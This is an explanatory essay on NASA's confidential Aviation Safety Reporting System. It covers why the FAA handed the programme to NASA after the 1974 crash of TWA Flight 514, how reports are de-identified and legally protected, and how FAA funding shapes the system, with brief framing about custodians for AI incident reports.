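# Keeping confidential safety reports away from the regulator: NASA, the FAA and AI incident reports

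## Why the FAA gave its reporting programme to NASA

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a confidential reporting service that NASA, the US space agency, has run since 1976 for people who work in American aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report hazards they have met and mistakes they have made, including mistakes that broke the rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes those rules and can fine pilots who break them or suspend their certificates. The FAA pays for the system's operation and receives its warnings and findings, but it does not learn who sent a report unless the report involves an accident or a crime. NASA had received more than 1,485,000 reports by September 2017, according to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a talk by the system's director (Connell, 2017).

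The custodian of a safety reporting system receives the reports, knows who sent them and decides what to release. The regulator makes or enforces safety rules and can penalise those who break them. In the aviation reporting programme, NASA is the custodian and the FAA is the regulator, though for about a year the FAA tried to be both. This history is relevant to AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused harm or could have done so. People who see an AI incident up close may have as much reason to keep quiet about it as a pilot who has flown too low. Which body could hold their reports is an open question, but aviation has used a custodian separate from the regulator for decades.

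### Flight 514 and the warning that stayed inside United

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport, diverted to nearby Dulles because of high crosswinds at National. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes, described what happened next in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975).

The aircraft was level at 7,000 feet, about 44 nautical miles from Dulles, when the controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12 without giving an altitude limit. The captain took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, the altitude shown in the approach chart's side view for a point six miles from the airport's navigation beacon. The chart's overhead view showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for a stretch of the route much further out. The captain noticed that figure on the way down,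 discussed it with the crew and decided that it did not apply to them. At about 11:10 a.m. the 727 hit the west slope of Mount Weather, Virginia, at an elevation of about 1,670 feet, roughly 25 nautical miles short of the airport. All 85 passengers and seven crew died.

Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place. They were also cleared for the approach to runway 12, descended to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles out, and landed without trouble. They realised how early they had descended only when they reviewed the approach afterwards. This was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The NTSB did not name the airline, but the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, the agency's later account of the crash, identifies it as United.

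United heard about the episode through a scheme it had started that January that let its pilots report to the company anonymously. United promised not to punish anyone based on a report, and not to volunteer anything to outsiders that would identify a crew member. After the October report, it asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and each read it correctly. The airline concluded that it did not need to recommend anything to the FAA.

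United contacted the FAA's control tower at Dulles, and the airline's representative understood that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 nautical miles out and follow the flights on radar when other duties allowed. Apart from that, United warned only its own crews, in a notice reminding them that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own. TWA's crews never saw the notice. According to Connell, no method existed for sharing the United pilots' experience with other airlines. The FAA concedes that the crash might not have happened if the information had been shared more widely.

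Pilots also had few ways to report safety problems directly to the FAA. Crews had to radio in faults in navigation equipment, but the agency had no formal system for reporting unsafe flight procedures around airports. Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept such problems from the FAA and the airlines because they feared punishment. The witnesses asked the FAA to set up a reporting system that gave its users immunity.

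### The FAA tries it alone

According to Eisenbraun's law-journal history, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), the Secretary of Transportation had assigned a group of senior pilots to work on air safety in the early 1970s, before the crash, and one of their main recommendations was an incident reporting programme. The crash prompted the FAA to act. On 30 April 1975 it opened its Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP), which invited pilots, controllers and anyone else who used the airspace to report deficiencies to the FAA itself.

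The FAA knew that it was asking people to incriminate themselves, and it offered two kinds of protection. One was use immunity, a promise not to use the report itself as evidence against anyone. The agency can still punish the same act if it learns of it some other way, such as from a radar record or a witness. The other was a penalty waiver (older sources call it transactional immunity), a promise not to penalise the reported violation even if other evidence proves it. Reynard, a director of NASA's system, describes the limits of the 1975 waiver in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The waiver covered people who reported promptly and others involved in the same incident, unless the case involved a crime, an accident, reckless operation, wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

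Most aviation organisations opposed the programme, even though a pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude and reported it was safer from punishment than one who said nothing. Eisenbraun writes that the FAA ran the programme "without result". Part of the reason was distrust left by an earlier study. In the 1960s and early 1970s the FAA had asked the aviation community to help study near collisions in the air, and participants came to believe that the agency had kept the data from them and had manipulated or left out some of it. A pilots' magazine later compared would-be reporters to citizens asked to work with the police who might punish them for it.

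It is unclear whether the FAA's programme received dozens of reports or hundreds. Eisenbraun calls the flow "light" but gives no count, and the FAA gave none when it announced the change of course the following spring. The judgement that the programme failed therefore rests on contemporary descriptions and on the FAA's decision to hand the work over.

### NASA takes over

The FAA and NASA signed their agreement on 15 August 1975, according to the FAA's *AC 00-46E* (2011), less than four months after the programme had opened. People feared that the FAA's programme would not provide genuine immunity, and a third party might overcome that fear, according to an entry from the FAA's official chronology reproduced in the blog post *FAA History Lesson* (2008). NASA's system started work on 15 April 1976. From that day, the FAA's circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) directed reporters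 to write to NASA instead of the FAA. The stated objective of the change was "to increase the flow of information". ASRP remained the name of the FAA's policy of inviting and protecting reports, while ASRS is the system that NASA designed and operates to carry it out.

NASA suited the role because it had no power to enforce aviation rules. It also wanted the reports for its own research. Researchers at its Ames Research Center in California studied human factors, meaning how people perceive, decide and make mistakes when they work with machines, and crashes were a poor source of data. Reynard notes that accidents are rare, the pilots are often dead, and survivors who admit an error may face ruinous legal claims. Investigators can usually establish what an aircraft did but have far more trouble establishing why its crew flew it that way. Near misses are common, the crew is alive to explain,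 and in most cases nobody has suffered a loss to sue over. Connell's *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting* lists support for human-factors research as part of the system's formal mandate. NASA's interest in the data probably helped, because it gave the agency a reason to want candid reports and to keep them coming, which an organisation that only collected reports would not have had.

The reports that United collected were anonymous, whereas NASA's are confidential, meaning that NASA knows who sent a report but does not tell others. A NASA analyst can therefore telephone the reporter when a report leaves something out. In 1979 about 16 per cent of reports needed such a call, and analysts reached roughly 70 per cent of those reporters, according to figures that Eisenbraun cites. NASA then de-identifies the report by removing whatever could reveal the reporter or others named in it.

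The aviation organisations wanted confidentiality to cover more than people's names. They would not recommend the new system to their members until the FAA agreed that the database would not mention individual airlines or the make and model of aircraft. A fault peculiar to one type of aircraft would be hard to spot in such records. Connell's slides show that by 2017 NASA was logging make and model in its internal screening data.

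In its first quarter the system received 1,464 reports, of which 1,407 contained information relevant to safety. *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, NASA's account of those months, also reports that 130 bulletins were sent to alert the FAA and others to possible hazards. NASA received replies about 108 of them, and in 70 of those cases somebody was taking action. The first-quarter rate was equivalent to nearly 5,900 reports a year. The designers had expected 2,000, and the rate stayed above 5,000 over the next few years, as Eisenbraun records.

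The similarity between the penalty waivers of 1975 and 1976 is evidence that moving the programme to NASA increased reporting. Both waivers covered everyone involved in an incident, with much the same exclusions, yet the first drew few reports when the FAA was collecting them. But the move was not the only change. The pilots' and controllers' organisations, which had mostly opposed the first programme, now urged their members to use the second, and airline names had been removed from the records. Some of that goodwill was itself a result of bringing in NASA, so the causes cannot be fully separated. People close to the system also gave much of the credit to the waiver. John Winant, who chaired the system's advisory subcommittee, wrote in 1979 that NASA had received 16,000 reports in under three years "largely because of" it. The FAA was then trying to withdraw the waiver, so Winant was arguing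 a case, but his claim is plausible. The waiver seems to have been enough only when combined with NASA's involvement. The early figures cannot show how many reports NASA would have received without any waiver.

### The argument for a separate recipient

The reasoning behind the move does not depend on anything peculiar to aircraft. It runs roughly as follows.

1. The people involved in an event often know things about why it happened that nobody else can supply.
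2. They hold back what others could use against them.
3. They put limited faith in a promise of protection when it comes from the body that could punish them.
4. A recipient with no power to punish will therefore hear more from them than the regulator would.

The first claim, that the way to learn why people did what they did is to ask them, is close to common sense. NASA's *ASRS*, the agency's own case for confidential reporting, starts from it. The testimony after Flight 514 is evidence of people's reluctance to incriminate themselves. Reynard also traces aviation reporting schemes back to the early 1940s and blames their disappointing yield mainly on people's hesitation to describe their own errors to an authority that could discipline them.

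The argument rests mainly on the claim about promises, and the FAA's experience in 1975 is the best evidence here for that claim. Some of the FAA's difficulty surely came from bad blood over the collision study, and a regulator with a better reputation might have done better, but any regulator would face part of it. An agency can drop a policy that it adopted by itself. An inspector who has read a pilot's confession also knows where to look for other evidence, and the pilot can't check whether a case that follows really began somewhere else. Sending the report to NASA removes that second worry, provided that NASA keeps the name to itself, because the reporter no longer has to trust an enforcement officer to ignore a report the officer has read. By about 2000, according to Connell, NASA had received more than 470,000 reports over 23 years without a breach of any reporter's confidentiality.

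Reporters still have to rely on the FAA, even though NASA holds their reports. NASA can keep reports confidential, but it cannot grant immunity because it has no penalties to waive. Only the FAA can promise not to use a report, or not to punish a violation it discovers independently. Reynard thought that a system might conceivably start without a penalty waiver, but that use immunity, the promise not to use a report, was essential. The arrangement therefore needs both a custodian that people trust and a regulator that has bound itself, and a trusted custodian without such a regulator offers reporters less than NASA does.

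The conclusion is also limited to how much people will say. It does not show that their reports accurately reflect how often things go wrong, and NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the events they describe.

NASA can report a hazard to those able to fix it, but it cannot redraw a chart or rewrite a controller's manual itself. Fear of punishment was only part of what went wrong before the crash of Flight 514, which led to the programme. Both TWA and the US Air Force had already told the FAA that pilots could misread "cleared for the approach" as permission to descend without restriction. The NTSB found that the FAA had known of the confusion over air traffic terminology for several years, and listed the agency's failure to act in time among the factors that contributed to the accident.

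## What the agreement lets each agency see and do

The arrangement between NASA and the FAA depends on the FAA's promise not to ask NASA for any report sent to the system, or for anything else that might reveal who was involved in an event, and on NASA's promise not to give the FAA such material. For an FAA official to get a name by asking NASA, both agencies would have to break their promises. Reynard quotes these promises from the agencies' memorandum of agreement, and the FAA repeats them in Advisory Circular 00-46F, the current edition of the programme's public terms, issued in April 2021. They cover everyone involved in the event, so a pilot who describes a controller's slip does not expose the controller to the FAA. They do not cover reports of crimes or accidents.

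### From the reporter to the public database

The form's detachable identification strip has spaces for the reporter's name, an address, telephone numbers, and the date and type of event. The rest of the form has boxes about the flight and space for a narrative. The version the FAA attached to its 1985 circular included a prompt for what the reporter believed "really caused the problem".

NASA manages the system, but a contractor's staff do most of the work on the reports. Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, won the first contract in April 1976. *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System* (Finlayson and Ims, 1983), a study of whether the US nuclear regulator should copy the aviation model, reports that Battelle hired retired pilots, air traffic controllers, flight surgeons and aviation lawyers. In 2018 the system had 28 full-time and part-time staff from outside the federal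 government, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). When a report comes directly from its author, those staff and the NASA managers above them are the people who could learn the author's name.

Most reports now reach NASA through airlines. NASA expects about 126,000 aviation reports a year, of which about 107,100 are copies that airlines forward from their own reporting schemes, according to NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the White House budget office. The airline has the account before NASA does and may know who wrote it. The agreement between NASA and the FAA covers NASA's copy but does not restrict the airline's.

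Two analysts screen each report within three working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* (2018). In earlier decades, a lawyer with an aviation background read the reports first. The analysts look for crimes, accidents and hazards that need urgent attention, not breaches of aviation rules. Finlayson and Ims record that the FAA has excused NASA from reporting any breaches it notices. An analyst who reads a pilot's admission that they flew at the wrong altitude can therefore treat it purely as safety information.

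NASA sends reports of crimes, such as hijacking, bomb threats and drug running, to the Justice Department and the FAA without removing the names. It sends accident reports, also with names, to the NTSB and the FAA. NASA uses the NTSB's legal definition of an accident, which is broadly an event that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. Reynard argues that the system's staff cannot put themselves above the law by withholding such information. NASA tells the people concerned that it has forwarded their reports and explains why they have lost their protection.

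The exceptions leave some risk for people who file reports. NASA's form warns them not to use it for accidents, but someone who misjudges what counts as an accident may send the regulator a signed account of their own mistake. The exceptions also limit the system largely to near misses and other hazards, so that people don't use it to hide evidence from crash investigators or prosecutors.

An analyst may call the reporter for more detail but, as Reynard notes, is not allowed to check the story with anyone else. NASA therefore cannot verify the reports it receives, but its enquiries do not reveal them to anyone else.

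Once the analyst has finished with the reporter, NASA stamps the identification strip with the date and sends it back as proof of filing. It keeps no copy except in accident and criminal cases. NASA's 2008 web page *Send Report Electronically* describes the same procedure for online reports, with staff printing the strip before they stamp and mail it. NASA's 2018 briefing adds that staff also remove the electronic record of the name and address. After that, NASA has no record of the reporter's name.

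The time allowed for NASA to de-identify a report has become less definite. In its 1976 circular, the FAA said that de-identification would normally take 24 to 48 hours. The 1985 figure was 72 hours, and the current circular requires only that NASA act in "a timely manner". Until NASA de-identifies a report, someone could still obtain the reporter's name from its files.

Analysts also de-identify the narrative by replacing the names of people and companies and the identifying numbers of aircraft with neutral substitutes. NASA then destroys the original reports. Each de-identified report has an accession number, which NASA says nobody can trace back to the reporter.

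NASA records broad categories for every report, but its analysts choose only some for full analysis and publication, which is the last step. AOPA put the share that reached the online database at about 7 per cent in 2018. The FAA carries the database on its own data portal, with reports going back to 1988. It also receives alerts about urgent hazards and can ask NASA to search for reports on a particular problem. These channels give the FAA more information about hazards than a casual visitor to the website would find, but they don't include names.

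### What the promises rest on

Several documents support these protections, and some would be much easier to change than others.

| Legal layer | What it does | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between NASA and the FAA | Gives NASA the reports and commits both agencies to confidentiality | The two agencies |
| Advisory Circular 00-46F | Publishes the promise and sets the terms of the penalty waiver | The FAA, by issuing a new edition |
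| 14 CFR 91.25, a federal aviation regulation | Stops the FAA from using the reports in enforcement | The FAA, through formal rulemaking, which normally requires public notice and comment |
| Freedom of Information Act, exemptions 5 and 6 | Lets NASA refuse public requests for identifying details | Congress; courts decide how far the exemptions reach |

NASA and the FAA have revised their agreement several times. They signed it on 15 August 1975 and modified it on 24 April 1979. The FAA's 1985 circular calls the version of 30 September 1983 a new agreement, but its current circular calls it an amendment. The agencies amended the agreement again on 13 August 1987, and the one now in force dates from 15 June 1999. The heads of the two agencies sign the agreement (NASA, 2016). Neither Congress nor the people who file reports have to approve a change.

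The circular is even easier to change, because the FAA issues it alone. The current text is the seventh edition since 1975. In it, the FAA promises not to fine or suspend a pilot who has reported a violation in time, but also states that the circular's contents "do not have the force and effect of law". The FAA narrowed the waiver of penalties in 1979 without ending the programme.

The regulation is firmer than the agreement but does less. Under 14 CFR 91.25, which dates from 1979, the FAA may not use the reports, or "information derived therefrom", in an enforcement action, again except in cases of crimes and accidents. The wording on derived information partly addresses the worry that inspectors would follow up a confession. Even if the FAA obtained a report, it could not lawfully use it as a lead to build a case.

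But the regulation provides only use immunity. It does not waive penalties or require NASA to keep names secret. It restrains only the FAA, so it would not stop a crash victim's lawyer from seeking a report or an employer from disciplining a pilot. The FAA describes it as applying to enforcement within part 91, the general rules for operating aircraft. In a case under another part, the reporter would have to rely on the broader promise in the circular.

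The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request government records, subject to exemptions. NASA relies on exemption 6, which protects personal privacy, and on exemption 5 for what it calls the "Deliberative Process Privilege". Exemption 6 fits a pilot's name and address well. Exemption 5 concerns communications within or between agencies, so it seems to fit a private pilot's letter less well, although it may fit NASA's own notes on the letter. Both exemptions generally allow an agency to withhold material but do not require it to.

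NASA's promise not to reveal names to the FAA therefore rests mainly on the agreement and the circular, which the agencies can change on their own. They have kept the promise for half a century, probably in part because both would lose the reports if they abandoned it. That incentive is a good reason to expect the promise to last, but it is a weaker safeguard than a statute.

### Whether a court could order disclosure

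A Freedom of Information exemption doesn't by itself excuse an agency from obeying a subpoena, which is a legal order to produce evidence or testify. Protection against subpoenas would have to come from another source.

No statute appears to specifically make these reports privileged. In its 2025 filing, NASA had to give the basis for its assurance of confidentiality "in statute, regulation, or agency policy". It cited the circular, 14 CFR 91.25 and the two exemptions, but cited no law that would shield the reports from a court.

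The federal law on voluntary safety information, 49 U.S.C. 40123, concerns disclosure by the FAA. The text in FAA's *14CFR Part193* (2022) protects information only if the head of the FAA finds that disclosure would discourage people from supplying information that helps the agency with safety and security, and that withholding it would be consistent with the agency's responsibilities. The law is a poor fit for names that NASA holds and the FAA has never received.

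The nearest court ruling concerns reports held by an airline. After a Comair aircraft crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006, Comair tried to keep reports from its Aviation Safety Action Program out of the resulting litigation. Such programmes let employees report safety problems under an agreement between their employer, the FAA and usually a union. *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (Nemsick, 2008) reports that Comair conceded that Congress had created no specific privilege for these reports but asked the court to read one into section 40123. The federal district court declined and found no protection in regulation or common law either.

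That ruling matters for the many reports that begin at an airline, because a litigant may be able to get the airline's copy without asking NASA. It does not settle what would happen to a report held by NASA. A judge might give more weight to a federal agency's promise of confidentiality than to an airline's, and NASA could raise arguments that Comair could not, though those arguments appear to be untested.

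The best protection for people whose reports NASA has finished processing is that NASA no longer has their names. It has returned each identification strip to the reporter and destroyed the original report, so a subpoena would produce a narrative without a name. If the agencies ended their agreement, NASA still could not identify these reporters, but people whose reports were waiting to be processed would depend on the legal promises.

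Even after deletion, somebody who already knew about a flight might recognise it from the published account. The reporter may also have kept a copy of the report. NASA's *Electronic Report Submission (ERS)* advises people not to save one on a shared computer, such as one at work.

### The pilot who misheard a clearance

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, gives an example in *Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID article about reporting AI incidents. Accascina was flying in California near Class B airspace, the controlled airspace around the busiest airports, which pilots need explicit permission to enter. A controller said to "remain clear", but another radio call drowned out the part that distinguished this from "you are cleared". Believing the controller had given permission, Accascina briefly crossed a corner of the airspace, then reported the mistake to NASA.

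The table compares that choice with two alternatives under the current rules. It assumes that the pilot qualifies for the penalty waiver.

| | Files only with NASA | Tells only the FAA | Radar catches the flight; pilot also files with NASA in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the FAA learns from the pilot's report | At most, a de-identified account | The pilot's name and admission | At most, a de-identified account |
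| Can the FAA use that report as evidence? | No | Yes | No |
| Can it find that the pilot broke a rule? | Only with evidence from another source | Yes | Yes, using radar and other evidence |
| Can it fine the pilot or suspend the certificate? | No | Yes | No |

If the pilot files only with NASA and nobody else noticed the incursion, the FAA has no case to pursue. The FAA may still learn that overlapping radio calls can make an instruction to stay out sound like permission to enter. AOPA's *NASA Reports*, a set of answers for pilots, explains that NASA does not tell the FAA that a particular pilot has filed.

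A pilot who reports directly to the FAA gives it the same safety information but also admits the violation to it. The regulation does not protect the pilot, because it covers reports submitted to NASA. The FAA might still be lenient, since its enforcement policy considers the violator's attitude and whether the violation was inadvertent, but leniency is at the agency's discretion. Also filing with NASA within the deadline should secure the penalty waiver, though the FAA would still know what the pilot had already told it.

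In the radar case, the FAA has its own evidence and can investigate as it would any other violation. It can also try to compel testimony. In 2013 it asked a federal court to enforce a subpoena against Tinney, a JetBlue crew member whose lawyer had said Tinney would not appear, according to *United States of America v. Tinney* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, 2014). That case did not involve a NASA report, but it illustrates that keeping NASA's files closed does not stop the FAA from questioning a crew.

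The pilot can still file with NASA after hearing from the FAA, and AOPA advises doing so. To avoid a fine or suspension, the pilot must meet all of these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of aviation law or rules in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
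- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot became aware of it or should have done.

A pilot who mishears a clearance may not know that anything went wrong until a controller calls, so it matters when the 10-day deadline starts to run. In 1985 the FAA counted the 10 days from the violation itself.

The stamped strip is the proof, and the pilot decides whether to show it to the FAA. Under the 1976 waiver, the FAA instead had 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had reported an incident. So that it could answer, NASA kept the date, time, place and type of each incident, but not the reporter's name. A single report could then secure the waiver for everyone involved, but today each person needs a separate report. Gilbert (2007), in *NASA clarifies its Aviation Safety Reporting System*, described pilots who had tried to file for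 themselves and their first officers together. NASA's staff warned that only the person named on the strip could claim the waiver.

The waiver removes the penalty but not the finding that a pilot broke a rule. That finding can make the pilot ineligible for a waiver if they commit another violation within five years. A pilot caught by radar therefore gains a lot by filing, but is still worse off than a pilot whose mistake is known only to NASA.

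### The advisory committee and the confidentiality record

NASA also has an advisory committee, which gives the system's users some say in how it works. In 1976 the FAA said the committee's members were drawn from the aviation industry, consumers, the Defense Department, NASA and the FAA. The current circular lists representatives of the aviation community, including NASA, the FAA and the NTSB.

The committee reviews the programme as a whole. According to NASA's case for confidential reporting, the agency meets the committee twice a year and shows it proposed policy changes before they take effect. Finlayson and Ims found in 1983 that the FAA paid part of the cost but had no direct role in management and took part only through its seat on the committee. A security group within the committee periodically checked that NASA was protecting reporters' identities, and advised NASA and the aviation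 community on its findings.

In 1982 the committee assessed whether the system was useful. It judged that 97.7 per cent of a sample of 353 reports were clearly relevant to aviation safety. The people it consulted agreed that reports would stop coming if reporters lost their anonymity.

The committee can only advise, but its members have some leverage. They helped develop the programme from the start and promoted it to their unions and memberships, and NASA gives them much of the credit for its acceptance. If NASA or the FAA weakened the promise over the members' objections, the members could withdraw their support and tell pilots and controllers to stop submitting reports.

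The FAA says in its current circular that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. It made the same claim in 1985, when the system had received more than 42,000 reports. The total now exceeds two million, according to NASA's overview of the programme, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

Both agencies have an interest in saying this, and a leak might be hard to detect, because a pilot facing an enforcement case cannot easily tell whether an inspector's first clue came from a report. Finlayson and Ims were more cautious in 1983, writing that there had been no "known" breach. The record is still impressive, since pilots' organisations would have good reason to publicise a violation and the committee gives them a place to raise one. NASA also returns the strips, so a leak could expose only the people whose reports it was still processing, apart from those in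 the accident and criminal cases that it forwards with names.

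## How the FAA pays for reports whose authors it cannot identify

The FAA pays NASA to collect and analyse the reports under an interagency agreement, an arrangement by which one federal agency buys work from another. The FAA has promised not to ask for names, but it still controls the funding. If it paid less, NASA could examine fewer reports closely, and if it paid nothing, the system might close.

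### From the FAA's budget to the analysts' pay

NASA supplements the FAA's funding with resources other than cash, presumably including the time of the managers who oversee the work.

NASA pays a contractor, currently the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, to process the reports. The firm also won the $9.1 million award announced in NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and Related Systems* (2004). According to NASA, the firm's 2016 contract had a potential value of about $33.9 million over five years, and its current contract, which began in February 2024, could be worth roughly $38.4 million by April 2029. The current contract also covers the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, a similar service for railway workers that NASA runs under an agreement with the Federal Railroad Administration.

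The $38.4 million is a ceiling. NASA orders work as needed, reimburses the firm's costs and adds a fixed fee, so it can order less if the FAA sends less money. The contract's first two years ended in April 2026, and extending it required NASA to exercise a two-year option. HigherGov's procurement record *80ARC024DA001* shows that only one firm bid and that NASA had committed $12.2 million by August 2025. It lists NASA's Ames Research Center as the funding office and does not mention the FAA.

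NASA's 2025 filing gives the clearest annual figure, a contract cost of about $3 million for processing reports in each of the two programmes. Labour accounts for $2.84 million of that, equipment and facilities for $100,000, and other direct costs, such as materials, software and publications, for $60,000. Because labour is about 95 per cent of the cost, any cut would mean fewer hours of analysis.

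On those figures, the aviation system spends about $24 on each of the 126,000 reports it expects in a year, and the railway system spends about $750 on each of its 4,000. The comparison is rough, because NASA gives the same round sum for both systems and most of the aviation reports are copies from airlines. But it indicates how little time an analyst can give to the average aviation report.

The cost seems to have risen recently. In its 2022 filing, NASA put it at $4.3 million a year, apparently for both systems together. If so, the combined cost had grown by about 40 per cent by 2025, while the number of reports NASA expected grew by about a quarter. NASA attributes the increase to higher labour and postage costs and to the extra reports. Aviation Week's *Improving ASRS* once put the cost to the FAA at less than $2 million a year.

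The FAA's side of the payment is much harder to find, because the chapter on the aviation safety office in the FAA's *FY 2027 President's Budget Submission* has no separate line for the system. The office's budget for fiscal 2026 was $1.8 billion, of which $3 million would be about a sixth of one per cent. People looking for savings could easily overlook an item that small, but the FAA could also drop it without much public argument.

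The money probably comes from that office, because trade groups appealed to its head when the FAA considered a cut around 2005. The office also includes the Flight Standards Service, which certifies and oversees pilots. The same official is therefore probably responsible for the inspectors feared by people who file reports and for funding the program that keeps those reports from the inspectors.

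### How much analysis the FAA buys

Every report gets a first reading, but further processing depends largely on funding. InvestigateWest, a nonprofit news organisation, reported that about ten part-time experts did this screening and that the system fully processed only 20 per cent of reports. Full processing meant contacting the person who filed the report, summarising the account and posting it in the public database. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest that the number of reports was reaching record highs while the system had been "flat-funded since 1997". AOPA's lower figure for 2018, about 7 per cent, measures only the share of reports that reached the database.

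A low share isn't necessarily a failure, because many reports describe familiar mistakes, and another account of a pilot overshooting an assigned altitude may add little. The first reading still catches urgent hazards. But analysts have less time to telephone reporters, so they learn less about why things went wrong. If nobody calls, NASA has to guard the reporter's name while making little use of it.

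Connell was arguing for more money, and the later filings suggest that the freeze eventually ended. But a budget that stays the same in dollars buys less work each year as wages rise. The FAA could therefore shrink the system's capacity without announcing a cut, a kind of control that outsiders can easily miss.

Concern about that capacity began before 1997. In August 1994, the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit chartered by Congress to advise on how government works, released a review of the system. Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Safety Digest 1994* records that the foundation's president served on the panel that assisted the review, and that the foundation reprinted the review in full that November. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA, considered the review thorough and complimentary.

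In its *Annual Report* (1995), the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel recommended that NASA and the FAA "restore the full capability of analysis, interpretation, and dissemination", and asked for electronic distribution and more educational work. The word "restore" implies that NASA had lost some of its ability to use the reports, even though, by the panel's account, it had kept the aviation community's trust.

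The FAA's money also affects which questions NASA can study. By about 2002, NASA had published 57 research studies based on the reports, on subjects such as rejected take-offs and hazards on airport ramps. It also answered requests from the FAA, the NTSB and Congress with analyses that took a week or two. Recent ones at the time covered disruptive passengers and pilots who strayed onto runways.

Requests like these let the FAA openly direct some of the analysts' attention, which is reasonable because it needs the answers. The greater risk is that requested work crowds out research NASA would have chosen itself, including research into the FAA's own procedures. NASA says that, as an independent administrator, it isn't tempted to filter the data to anyone's advantage. There is no sign that the FAA has used its money to block a study, but some of the reports it pays NASA to analyse involve its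 own charts and controllers.

### The cut that the FAA considered

Around 2005 the FAA considered a cut that could have closed the system. It warned that it might withhold funding because of "budgetary shortfalls", according to *Trade Groups Move To Stop ASRS Funding Cut* in the trade publication AIN. Aviation Week's *NBAA, NATA Concerned About Future of Aviation Safety Reporting System* reported that officials had discussed eliminating "the remaining $400,000". The word "remaining" suggests that the FAA had already spent or cut the rest of the money.

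On 16 June two trade groups, the National Business Aviation Association and the National Air Transportation Association, wrote to object to Nicholas Sabatini, the FAA's associate administrator for aviation safety. They argued that without the system the FAA would lose thousands of reports that other safety programmes relied on heavily. The system survived, and AIN's *Happy 30th to Safety Reporting System* credits the business aviation association and other trade groups with helping to prevent the cut.

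The FAA gave a shortage of money as its reason for considering whether to end the reporting system, and nothing suggests that it was trying to learn reporters' names or punish NASA for what the reports contained. But a custodian can lose its funding for ordinary reasons, and the agreement and circular that protect reporters did not stop the FAA from considering closure.

The system's users were its main protection. The FAA needs the cooperation of the people and companies who fly, so their objections had some influence. This protection works best when a cut is sudden and somebody hears about it in time. A gradual fall in the share of reports that analysts examine is much harder for a trade group to protest.

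### The alarm of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, NASA published a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, inviting comments on its safety reporting systems, including whether NASA needed to collect the reports and whether they had practical use. Cowing (2025), in *Is NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Doomed?*, took this to mean that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, was debating whether to keep the systems. Two days later, NASA replied that the notice was a routine renewal under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995. Cowing updated the article to note that NASA had used the same standard wording in previous years.

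That law generally requires the government to review information-collecting programmes at least every three years, as Wiles's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explained to AOPA's members that June. An AOPA director acknowledged that some people feared cuts but said the association had heard that the review was routine. AOPA encouraged pilots to comment anyway.

NASA received 640 comments on the 2025 notice and described them as overwhelmingly supportive. Several praised NASA as a third party with no enforcement role. The equivalent notice in 2022 drew one comment, from AOPA, which suggested improvements to the forms. AOPA had asked its members to write in 2025, so the number of comments is better evidence of how quickly users can mobilise than of what pilots in general think.

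The notice was about permission to collect information, so the response did not settle any questions about funding. Commenters suggested a mobile app, dictation and AI to process reports, all of which would cost money, although one warned that automation would harm safety if it could not guarantee that reports were untraceable. NASA said that it and the FAA were considering a mobile-friendly form and better processing, "pending resource availability". The FAA's budget can therefore affect how easy it is to file a report and how closely anyone reads it.

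### What the 2026 budgets mean

The FAA's recent budget figures show neither a cut to the reporting system nor any protection for it. Congress gave the agency $22.57 billion for fiscal 2026, and the agency has requested $22.35 billion for 2027, according to Broderick's *FAA Budget Request Is Slight Reduction From Current Year*. Those totals are thousands of times larger than the system's cost, so they indicate very little about its prospects.

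The FAA figures for the aviation safety office are somewhat more useful:

| Aviation safety office | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries and expenses | $1,523 million | $1,509 million | $1,533 million |
| Programme costs | $309 million | $291 million | $303 million |
| Total | $1,832 million | $1,800 million | $1,836 million |

Programme costs fell by nearly 6 per cent in 2026, much more steeply than salaries and expenses. If the payment to NASA comes from that part of the budget, it had to compete for less money in 2026, whether or not the FAA reduced it. The 2027 request would reverse most of the drop. It also includes $21.8 million for new initiatives to speed up certification and oversee manufacturers, aircraft operators and air navigation providers more closely, but none of that money is specifically for the reporting system.

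NASA's own budget matters less directly, because the FAA pays for processing the reports. A cut at NASA would threaten its in-kind contributions and perhaps the managers who supervise the contractor. Those managers would be hard to replace because, although the FAA could make up lost funding, having its own staff do their work would end the separation that reporters rely on.

### Other ways to pay

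Other funding methods would free NASA from the FAA's budget decisions, but each would make it depend on somebody else.

| Method | Who could reduce the money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by the FAA, as now | The FAA | The regulator can cut it quietly |
| Direct appropriation | Congress | The money is subject to yearly politics |
| Industry levy | Whoever sets the rate | The firms that pay also appear in the reports |
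| Endowment | Its trustees, within its terms | Income may not keep up with the number of reports |

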